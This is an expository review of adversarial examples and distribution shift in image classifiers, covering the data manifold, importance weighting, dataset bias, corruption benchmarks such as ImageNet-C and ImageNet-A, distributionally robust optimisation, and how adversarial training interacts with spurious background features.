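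The data manifold is the set of all images that the process behind the training data can produce. An image can be close to the training data without being on the manifold, like a point just above a sheet of paper. If adversarial examples lie off the manifold, even an unlimited supply of ordinary training images would never include one.

Nobody can tell whether a slightly altered photograph is on the data manifold, since lenses and file compression also cause small distortions. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) therefore invented a task in which they controlled how every image was generated. The network has to decide whether the curve in an image crosses itself. Each curve is determined by 1,200 numbers, and a program computes the correct label.

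They trained a network on 66 million of these images, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet, and it labelled 98.75% of new ones correctly. They then attacked it in two ways with PGD:

- **Changing the pixels.** With perturbations capped at an L2 norm of 0.15, which are very hard to see, accuracy fell to 12.86%.
- **Changing the 1,200 numbers behind the curve.** The result is always another curve that the process could have produced, so the attack never leaves the manifold. The researchers recomputed the correct label each time and tried nine sizes of change. Accuracy never fell below 94.8%.

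Keeping the attack on the manifold therefore removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors. The caps on the two attacks are not comparable, since one applies to pixels and the other to the numbers used to generate them, but the attack on the curves failed at every size. Most of the remaining errors were on hard cases, such as curves that almost touch. The researchers call these errors excusable because people find the same images difficult.

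In a second experiment, Kindermans and Staats enlarged the manifold by training a network on curves with random noise added to the pixels, so that the training data covered slightly altered images. Under the same attack on the pixels, this network scored 92.84% instead of 12.86%.

This seems to conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training on noisy MNIST digits gave almost no protection. The size of the noise probably explains much of the difference. In the curve experiment, the noise had a typical L2 norm of 4.8, or 32 times the cap on the attack. On MNIST, both the noise and the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25.

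Kindermans and Staats doubt that noise would work as well on photographs. When they doubled the width and height of the curve images, and doubled the cap to keep the change per pixel the same, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack was 88.52%. Larger images have more space around the manifold, so covering that space takes more data. ImageNet is also far smaller than their training set, and many of its photographs could reasonably have more than one label. They expect that networks trained on a larger, cleaner version of ImageNet would still have adversarial examples.

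Some failures on photographs also seem to lie on the manifold. Engstrom and colleagues caused errors on ImageNet with tilted pictures. ImageNet may contain few photographs tilted by 30 degrees, but a camera can easily produce them.

The curve experiments are good evidence that missing training data can cause most adversarial errors in a network that has otherwise learned its task almost perfectly. They don't establish the same for photographs, where networks have learned less well and nobody knows the manifold. Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that the experiments also don't rule out non-robust features. A network could rely on a faint pattern that is reliable on the manifold but easy to reverse just off it.

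Hein and colleagues' experiment with noise gives some support for a link in photographs. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise, without using any adversarial examples. Its average confidence on adversarially altered photographs was 63%, compared with 100% for an ordinary network.

### Changes that a classifier ignores

An adversarial example exploits a classifier that is too sensitive. Classifiers can also be too insensitive, keeping the same label when the picture has become something else. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to find such cases in ordinary networks.

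Their method starts from one photograph, say of a goose, and moves towards another, say of a Scottish terrier. At each step it takes the difference between the current image and the terrier, removes the part that points along the gradient of the network's confidence in "goose", and moves along what remains. Moving at right angles to the gradient leaves that confidence almost unchanged, and an image with 150,528 pixel values has 150,527 independent directions in which to do so. The method then adds a small correction to restore any lost confidence, and stops if the confidence drops too far.

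They applied it to five ImageNet photographs, of a goose, a terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver, and tried to turn each one into each of the others. The final images looked almost exactly like their targets, but a ResNet-50 still gave them the original label with high confidence. It also gave that label with high confidence to every mixture along the straight line between the original and final images. The region classified as "goose" therefore extends to images that look like dogs, gowns and cleavers.

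The last picture in the sequence is also an adversarial example, because it looks like the terrier photograph and differs from it only slightly, but the network labels it "goose". The network seems too sensitive if one starts from the terrier, since a slight change alters the label, and too insensitive if one starts from the goose, since even a large change does not. The new finding is that the goose photograph can be changed gradually into the altered terrier while the network remains confident in the label "goose" throughout.

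An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the same problem. Some of its final images showed faint traces of the original photograph, but Balasubramanian and colleagues found most differences hard to see. They judged this by eye from a few examples, so it is uncertain how often people would notice the changes. But the result is consistent with what Tramèr and colleagues found when they altered MNIST digits by hand.

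## Distribution shift: when new images differ from the training images

A classifier's blind spots can cause errors even when no one is searching for them, because the images it classifies in use often differ from those it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. It violates the i.i.d. assumption behind test scores, and adding more test images from the training distribution does not fix the problem.

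### Three kinds of shift

Write p(x, y) for the probability of drawing an image x together with its correct label y. This joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

p(x) describes which images appear, and p(y | x) describes which label is correct for a given image. In the second version, p(y) is how common each class is, and p(x | y) describes what images of each class look like. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

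- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Biologists move a wildlife camera from open desert to a wooded canyon. The pictures look different, but a picture of a coyote still shows a coyote.
- **Label shift:** p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. Deer migrate into the area and go from 10% of the photographs to 60%, though each deer looks the same as before.
- **Concept shift:** p(y | x) changes. Taxonomists split one species into two, so some old photographs now have a different correct label.

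Label shift is easy to correct if someone knows the new class frequencies. Suppose 10% of the training photographs showed deer, and the classifier gives a blurry new picture a 30% probability of showing one. If 60% of the new photographs show deer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a deer by 0.6/0.1 and the probability of anything else by 0.4/0.9. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives an 85% probability of a deer. Concept shift is harder to notice, because the images may look exactly as before and only new labels reveal it.

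Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, list all three kinds of shift among many others and point out that a deployed model has to handle several at once. For example, the canyon probably has different animals as well as different scenery.

### Importance weighting

In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed a correction for covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It multiplies the loss on each training example by

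w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x),

which is how much more common such an input is in use than in training. Suppose 80% of a camera's training photographs date from daytime, but 80% of those it takes in use date from night. Two classifiers are available.

| | Share in training | Share in use | Weight | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 5% | 12% |
| Night | 20% | 80% | 4 | 30% | 15% |

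On the training mixture, A has an error rate of 10% and B 12.6%, so ordinary training would select A. In use, A would get 25% wrong and B only 14.4%. Weighting gives these in-use error rates using only the training photographs. For A, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 25%.

Shimodaira proved that, with enough data, this ratio is the best weight when the model cannot fit the truth exactly and must trade errors on some images against errors on others. If the model can fit the truth exactly, weighting is unnecessary and only adds noise. In the example, the noise makes 1,000 weighted training photographs only as informative as about 308 photographs from the camera in use.

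Reweighting fails when the training data don't cover the new conditions. If only 2 of the 1,000 training photographs were taken at night, each gets a weight of 400, and together they account for 80% of the total weight. If none were taken at night, calculating the weight requires dividing by zero, and reweighting daytime photographs cannot show what a coyote looks like in the dark. This is a common problem with photographs, since a camera in a new place may never record a background that appears in the training set. Large networks add another difficulty, because once a network fits every training image, there is almost no loss left to reweight.

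### Datasets that differ from one another

Two years before Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples, Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, asked whether the standard collections of photographs represented the same visual world. They trained a linear SVM to identify which of twelve datasets an image came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. A classifier given only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The datasets differed in the car pictures they contained. Those in Caltech-101 tended to be side views, for example, and those in ImageNet tended to show racing cars.

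They then trained classifiers to find images containing a car, each using 500 images with cars and 2,000 without from one dataset, and tested each classifier on six datasets. The scores are average precision, which is 100 if every image with a car ranks above every image without one.

| Test images from | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 10.6 |
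| LabelMe | 34.0 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

These classifiers predate deep networks and had little training data, so the sizes of the drops are mainly of historical interest, but the causes Torralba and Efros suggest are still relevant. Collectors choose different scenes and photographers frame objects in habitual ways, which both change p(x). Annotators disagree about categories, such as "grass" and "lawn", which changes p(y | x). Each dataset also has its own sample of images without the object, so a classifier may not have been trained on the things it later mistakes for a car.

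The guessing game is harder to interpret. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with three huge web datasets, and a modern network identified an image's source 84.7% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noted that people had scored only 45.4% on this task, while a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. They attributed much of the networks' success to the images' original resolutions, which leave faint traces after resizing. When they grouped images by content instead, accuracy fell nearly to chance. Two datasets can therefore be easy to tell apart even if their images show much the same things. A classifier's loss of accuracy when it moves from one dataset to another, as in the car experiment, is better evidence of a shift that matters.

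### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Wildlife cameras allow a cleaner test, because a fixed camera keeps the same background and nobody chooses what to photograph. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on images from ten of the cameras, using only even-numbered days. They then tested it on images from odd-numbered days at those ten cameras and on images from nine cameras not used in training.

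The network mislabelled 19.06% of the animal photographs from familiar places and 41.04% of those from new ones. The two groups had a similar mix of species overall, so label shift probably explains little of the gap.

Unfamiliar backgrounds are a likely cause of errors on new images. Beery and colleagues show a commercial system that recognised cows in an alpine pasture but not on a beach. When they cropped the photographs to the animals, the network's error rate fell to 8.14% in familiar places and 19.56% in new ones. Removing most of the background halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new cameras. The background therefore cannot be the whole explanation, as cropped animals still differ between places in lighting, viewing angle and type of camera.

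### Noise, blur and fog

A common corruption is an image degradation that nobody designed to fool a classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet validation images altered by 15 computer-generated corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The networks tested on it were trained only on clean images.

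Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet. For each corruption, it adds up the network's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet. The average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which means its error rates were, on average, about three quarters of AlexNet's.

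ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, 23.9% compared with 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second score from the increase in errors that each corruption caused. On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Several years of better networks had raised accuracy on both clean and corrupted images without reducing the increase in errors caused by corruption.

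Other changes did reduce it. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, scored 80.1 on the second measure. Adding artistically repainted photographs to ResNet-50's training data weakened its bias toward texture and lowered its mCE to 69.3.

Even mild changes to an image made the labels unstable. When a picture's scale changed gradually over a sequence of frames, a ResNet-18 switched labels from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time.

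### A second test set for ImageNet

The tests above all involve a change that a person can identify. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead tried to change nothing when they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original sources and instructions. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals and had online workers confirm the labels.

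| Test | Classifier | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best of those tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best of those tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The new ImageNet test set has 10,000 images, so the drop in accuracy is too large to be due to chance. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the old ones. Overfitting was another possible explanation, because researchers had been using the old test sets to choose their models for years. But the newest models, which had had the most opportunity to overfit, generally lost less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out an equal amount of overfitting in every model.

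The difficulty of a new test set depended on which correctly labelled photographs it included. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who agree that it shows the class. When the new set matched the original's selection frequencies, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower when the new set used only images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher when it used the images with the most agreement.

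The first of these figures is surprising, because images that are equally clear to people should be about equally hard for classifiers. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains it by the small number of workers, about ten per image, which lets an unclear photograph sometimes get many votes by luck. Flickr's unfiltered photographs include many more unclear ones than ImageNet does, so a Flickr image with eight votes out of ten is more likely to have got them by luck than an ImageNet image with the same score. Matching the two sets by votes therefore made the new test set's images less clear than ImageNet's.

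When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for the bias left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, give or take 1.5. The scores did fall, but most of the drop came from an unintended covariate shift towards less clear pictures.

### Photographs selected because a network failed

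*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. The researchers downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and kept only those that two versions of ResNet-50 got wrong. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures. The filter left 8,925, and a limit on how often each confusion could appear reduced these to 1,452. The researchers then picked 80 clear ones by hand. Nobody altered the photographs, so the mistakes they cause are ordinary errors, despite the word "adversarial" in the title.

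A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% of ImageNet-A images correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal images of the same classes. People score an estimated 90% on ImageNet-A. The 2.17% does not estimate accuracy on any natural source of photographs, because the way the images were selected guaranteed that a similar network would do badly. Networks of other designs also failed on the same pictures, which is more informative. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%.

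Many of the errors came from the objects' surroundings. Networks associated feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Across different frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed from "cliff" to "lynx" to "fox squirrel". Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images raised ResNet-50's accuracy to only 11.41%.

### Results for large vision models

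Training on far broader data narrowed some of these gaps. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the web and labels a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2%. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet scored 2.7% and CLIP 77.1%. On the re-collected test set, the ResNet lost 11.9 points and CLIP 6.1. One likely reason is that many kinds of pictures rare in ImageNet are common on the web.

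Researchers still use the old tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and the re-collected set among its benchmarks, and *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats all three as covariate shift. But training data from the web may already contain corruptions that ImageNet lacks, so *LAION-C* (2025) offers a separate benchmark for web-scale models.

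Ordinary image editing still affects such models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of change, including JPEG compression and brightness and contrast adjustments. The models' internal descriptions of images were generally not robust to these changes, which also reduced classification accuracy.

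Real cameras can cause much larger losses in accuracy. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers, including models trained on images and text, on photographs of ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen or printed. They grouped the conditions by the classifiers' average accuracy, which was below 20% in the "extreme" group. These averages include weaker models, so the best ones may do considerably better.

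The same study supports using computer-generated corruptions as a guide to real ones. Wei and colleagues took the images a classifier labeled correctly and ranked them by the probability it still gave the correct label after these corruptions were applied. Under mild conditions, the 20% with the lowest probabilities accounted for 67% of the later failures on photographs of screens and 45% on photographs of prints. The lowest 20% by confidence on the clean images accounted for 58% and 36%.

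In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on biological images, at 546 wildlife-camera sites without any training on the site being tested. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 sites but was between 50% and 80% at another 162. This suggests progress since 2018, but the task was also easier because the researchers cropped the photographs around the animals and told the model which species to expect.

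Training on a site's own photographs did not reliably help. At 20 of the cameras, BioCLIP 2 averaged 75.8% without local training. After straightforward training on all earlier photographs from the same camera, it averaged only 53.2% on photographs from the next period. Jeon and colleagues attribute this drop to the small number of pictures of some species and to changes in both the animals and the background from one period to the next. A more careful method, which adjusted fewer weights and compensated for rare species, raised the average to 82.2%. Researchers do not yet know how to predict at which new sites the model will work without local training.

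## Whether adversarial examples are a kind of distribution shift

Adversarial examples do not come from the training distribution, so one could count them as a distribution shift, like fog or relocated cameras. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) calls them "another troubling distribution shift". The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) instead divides robustness benchmarks into two top-level categories, adversarial and natural. The question matters in practice because, if attacks and natural shifts are one problem, training a classifier to withstand one should help with the other.

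### The case for yes

If an attacker alters every image drawn from the training distribution p, the altered images follow a new distribution, q. By definition the correct labels stay the same, so this is a covariate shift, and the classifier's error rate under attack is its average error on q.

Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, use one set of definitions for attacks and natural changes. They describe a type of alteration by how likely it is to turn an image into each possible altered version, and measure how often the classifier's label stays the same. For corruptions, they average this frequency over all images. For attacks, they count only the images whose label stays the same under every permitted alteration.

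Suppose a classifier labels 95% of ordinary images correctly, and an alteration changes the correct label of 1% of images and the classifier's label of 4%. The classifier still labels at least 90% of the altered images correctly. This is true of any type of alteration, whether fog or an attacker causes it.

### The case for no

A wildlife camera in a canyon takes the same photographs whichever classifier will label them, so biologists can test every classifier on one sample. An attacker chooses the test distribution q after studying the classifier, so q depends on the classifier and changes again when it is retrained. A stored set of adversarial examples therefore cannot replace the attacker in a test. Some adversarial examples also fool other models, which weakens this objection but does not remove it, since Nakkiran designed examples that fooled their target but almost never fooled a freshly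 trained network.

ImageNet-A is a fixed set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models on it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, a much larger gain than on test sets that weren't filtered this way. Newer models would not have caught up like this if an attacker had chosen new images against each one.

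For a given classifier and attack, the altered images follow a shifted distribution. But accuracy under attack in general is not the same as accuracy on any single distribution that someone could sample in advance.

### Guarding against the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation accommodates both points by training against a whole set of distributions. It looks for the classifier f that solves

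minimise over f: max E_q[ L(f(x), y) ], with the maximum over all q such that dist(q, p) ≤ δ.

The maximum comes after the choice of the classifier f, so q can depend on f, as it does in an attack. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, motivate the method with covariate shift, changes of domain and adversarial attacks.

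Whether adversarial examples count as a distribution shift depends largely on how one measures the distance between distributions. Measures called f-divergences compare how probable each image is under p and q. They work well when q only makes existing kinds of image more or less common, as in importance weighting. Sinha and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far images must be moved, at minimum, to turn p into q. Distributions close to p by this measure can include images that never occur under p, such as slightly altered photographs. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds close links between adversarial training and Wasserstein distances, but no strong theoretical connection with divergences.

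Adversarial training is a special case of the formula above. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) rule out any change to an image's correct label. If the distance between distributions is then measured as the furthest that any image has to move, the formula becomes the objective that Mądry and colleagues used, with δ as the usual cap ε.

If the distance is instead an average over images, the attacker becomes stronger. Suppose four images lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 5 from the decision boundary. With a cap of 0.3 on each image, the attacker can push two across. With a cap of 0.3 on the average, the attacker can move the images by a total of 1.2, which is exactly enough to push the first three across.

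Bai and colleagues also worked out the worst distribution for small δ. The attacker moves each image along the classifier's gradient, and the fast gradient sign method and PGD are special cases of this. Under an L-infinity cap, the average loss rises by about δ times the sum of the loss's absolute slopes at all the pixels, averaged over images. Tiny changes add up through the same sum in a linear classifier.

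Sinha and colleagues replace each training image z₀ with the image z that maximises the loss minus γ times the squared distance from z₀, then train on z. If the loss is smooth and the penalty γ is large enough, this penalised loss has a single peak, so gradient steps lead to the true worst case. They can then put an upper bound on the average loss under any distribution within a given distance. The guarantee covers only small to moderate changes and excludes ReLU networks, and training takes five to ten times as long as usual.

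Attacks and shifts therefore share a formal framework, but a guarantee covers a natural shift only if the shift lies within δ, as some do. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for linear models, robustness to small perturbations that preserve the correct answer implies robustness to equally small shifts in the average input. A camera that makes every picture slightly brighter would cause roughly this kind of shift. Moving a camera from desert to canyon changes most pixel values by far more than any usual δ. Raising δ enough to include the canyon would also allow changes that turn a coyote into a deer, which would make the original labels wrong.

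### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Random noise has a much more direct link to adversarial examples. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a classifier's errors on noisy images predict how close its adversarial examples are to the original images.

Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to each of an image's n values. Nearly all noisy copies lie at a distance of about σ√n from the original, close to the surface of a sphere. If the classifier is linear, its boundary is a plane that cuts through the sphere, and the errors are all the points on the far side of the plane.

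Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can carry a copy across it. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If the plane is at distance d, the share of noisy copies that cross it is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image when σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away from the image. If the image had only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error. In the usual ImageNet format, the ratio would be about 167.

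On CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 99% in noise still implies an error that an attacker can reach by changing each pixel value by about one 8-bit step. Even in much heavier noise, with σ = 0.6, a linear classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ for its nearest error to be more than a distance of 5 away.

### How well real networks fit

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which deep networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabeled 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's predictions.

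The predictions are less accurate for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the researchers predicted a "frog" error at a distance of 0.081 and found one at 0.159. Their prediction corresponds to an error rate in noise of 2.1%, but the published rate is 0.21%, which would give a distance of 0.115. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, they predicted a "miniature poodle" error at 0.246 and found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at 0.024. At the noise level they used, a flat boundary that close would make the classifier mislabel 38% of noisy copies.

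An isoperimetric inequality limits how far noisy images, though not clean ones, can be from a classifier's errors. If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of an image's copies under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, at least half of all the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This holds whatever the shape of the error region, and the distance is greatest when the boundary is flat. All five networks tested were already close to this limit, so attacks on their noisy images could not become much harder unless the networks made fewer mistakes in noise.

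If the link is real, training against one problem should help with the other, and to some extent it does. Networks trained on noisy images became moderately more robust to attacks. Several published defences that later proved ineffective against attacks had not improved accuracy on noisy images either. The table gives the accuracy of three networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity.

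| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Fog and reduced contrast are clear exceptions. At the most severe contrast setting, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. Both corruptions shrink the differences between pixel values across the whole picture, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences may fail to detect much of the picture's content.

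The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is another exception. It resists small perturbations, but its accuracy on images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3) was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to convert each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but makes the network far from linear.

Robustness to noise can be narrow. An ImageNet network that was trained with noise correctly labelled 57% of images under the benchmark's heaviest Gaussian noise. It scored 10% on the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference the compression makes.

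*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) reviews a disagreement in which some researchers attribute adversarial examples to errors on noisy images, while others derive robustness to noise from robustness to attacks. In the half-space picture, neither weakness causes the other, because both depend on how far the image is from the boundary. That distance is a convincing explanation for vulnerability to both attacks and noise-like corruptions, but it doesn't explain the results for fog.

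### Natural shifts are a different matter

Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to photographs that nobody has altered. A model that is more accurate on ImageNet is usually more accurate on other test sets too, so they first removed this effect. From 78 ordinary models, they calculated the accuracy β(a) to expect on a shifted test set from a model with accuracy a on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is

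ρ = (accuracy on the shifted set) − β(accuracy on the standard set).

If models that score 80% on ImageNet typically score 68% on the shifted set, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

Models with high effective robustness to corruptions were only slightly more likely to do better than expected on the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues re-collected (a correlation of 0.24). For robustness to PGD attacks, the correlation was practically zero (−0.05). This test set may be poorly suited to showing a benefit, since Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of its difficulty to less clear pictures. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they compared these artificial tests with their other natural shifts.

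There were two partial exceptions:

- **Neighbouring video frames.** One test takes the worst answer among video frames that look almost the same. Adversarially trained models beat expectations by an average of 6.7 points on one such dataset and 4.9 on another. They had given up so much ordinary accuracy, however, that on the first dataset the adversarially trained ResNet-50s still scored 8.5 points below the ordinary version.
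- **Paintings and sculptures.** On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, one adversarially trained model beat expectations by 22.7 points. It was also 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, so here the benefit was real.

The first exception is easy to understand because the change from one frame to the next is small, like the perturbations used in training. The second may be related to texture. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks seem to rely less on texture, and a painting of a dog has the shape of a dog but the texture of paint.

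Taori and colleagues could not test distributionally robust optimisation, because they knew of no ImageNet models trained that way. Only training on much more data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. CLIP's larger gains the following year also came with far more varied training data.

### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Adversarial training can make classifiers perform worse under some natural shifts. Moayeri and colleagues distinguish core features, which determine the correct label, from spurious ones, which only correlate with it in the training data. A bird's shape is a core feature, for example, and the water behind it is a spurious one.

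Their explanation starts from a linear model. Under an L2 cap of ε, an attacker can change the model's output by at most ε times the L2 norm of its weights. Suppose one model puts a weight of 1 on the bird, and another puts 0.5 on the bird and 0.5 on the background. The attacker can shift the first model's output by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker must split the allowed change between two features. Adversarial training therefore favors using the background as well. Under an L-infinity cap, the attacker can change each feature by the full ε, so the maximum shift is ε for both models. Spurious features such as the background then help only if they vary on a larger scale than core features such as the bird, which makes them harder for the attacker to reverse.

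To test this on images, they used 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with the L2 norm and ten with the L-infinity norm. One measure was the background gap, the accuracy a network loses when objects appear on random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from other images of the same class. Nine of the ten L2-trained networks had a larger gap than ordinary networks, compared with five of the ten L-infinity ones. One L2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

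The Waterbirds dataset consists of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. All ten networks adversarially trained against L2 perturbations, and six of those trained against L-infinity perturbations, lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background didn't match the bird.

The effect appeared only where a shift breaks such associations. On ImageNet-C, whose corruptions degrade object and background together, the adversarially trained networks kept about the same share of their ordinary accuracy as standard networks. They kept a smaller share than standard networks on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs of household objects that workers took in their homes. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to spurious features, but ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, so backgrounds may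 not explain the whole loss.

These results can be reconciled with the idea that classifiers are fragile because they rely on the wrong patterns, since a robust feature need not be relevant to the object. A stretch of water is robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense because no small perturbation can turn it into a meadow. Adversarial training favours features that small perturbations cannot reverse, whether or not they belong to the object. When Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a faint red or green tint that tended to match the class, networks became more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints.

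### When perturbations help and when they harm

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that the harm from training on adversarially perturbed data depends on the dataset. They analysed a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, and described the problem by the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label and by how cleanly each feature separates the two classes. They trained a classifier on clean data, perturbed the data against it, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and compared the two on test data where the spurious feature did not help predict the label.

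Perturbations under either norm could make the second classifier worse if the spurious feature nearly always agreed with the label and separated the classes more cleanly than the core feature. L-infinity perturbations could improve the classifier if the bias was moderate, meaning that the spurious feature agreed with the label less consistently, or if the bias was strong but the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one.

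This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed, but nobody can yet use it to predict what will happen with a given set of photographs. The analysis covers linear classifiers and perturbs the data only once, whereas adversarial training perturbs it at every step. Full adversarial training gave matching results, but only on artificial data with two features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how cleanly features separate the classes in real images.

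### Matching the remedy to the shift

Remedies therefore do not generally transfer between attacks and natural shifts. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that accuracy under attack is a lower bound on accuracy under any change the attacker could have made, but guarantees nothing about other changes. Nobody has a mathematical description of the possible changes for most common corruptions, so researchers cannot simply replace the norm cap with a better set of allowed changes.

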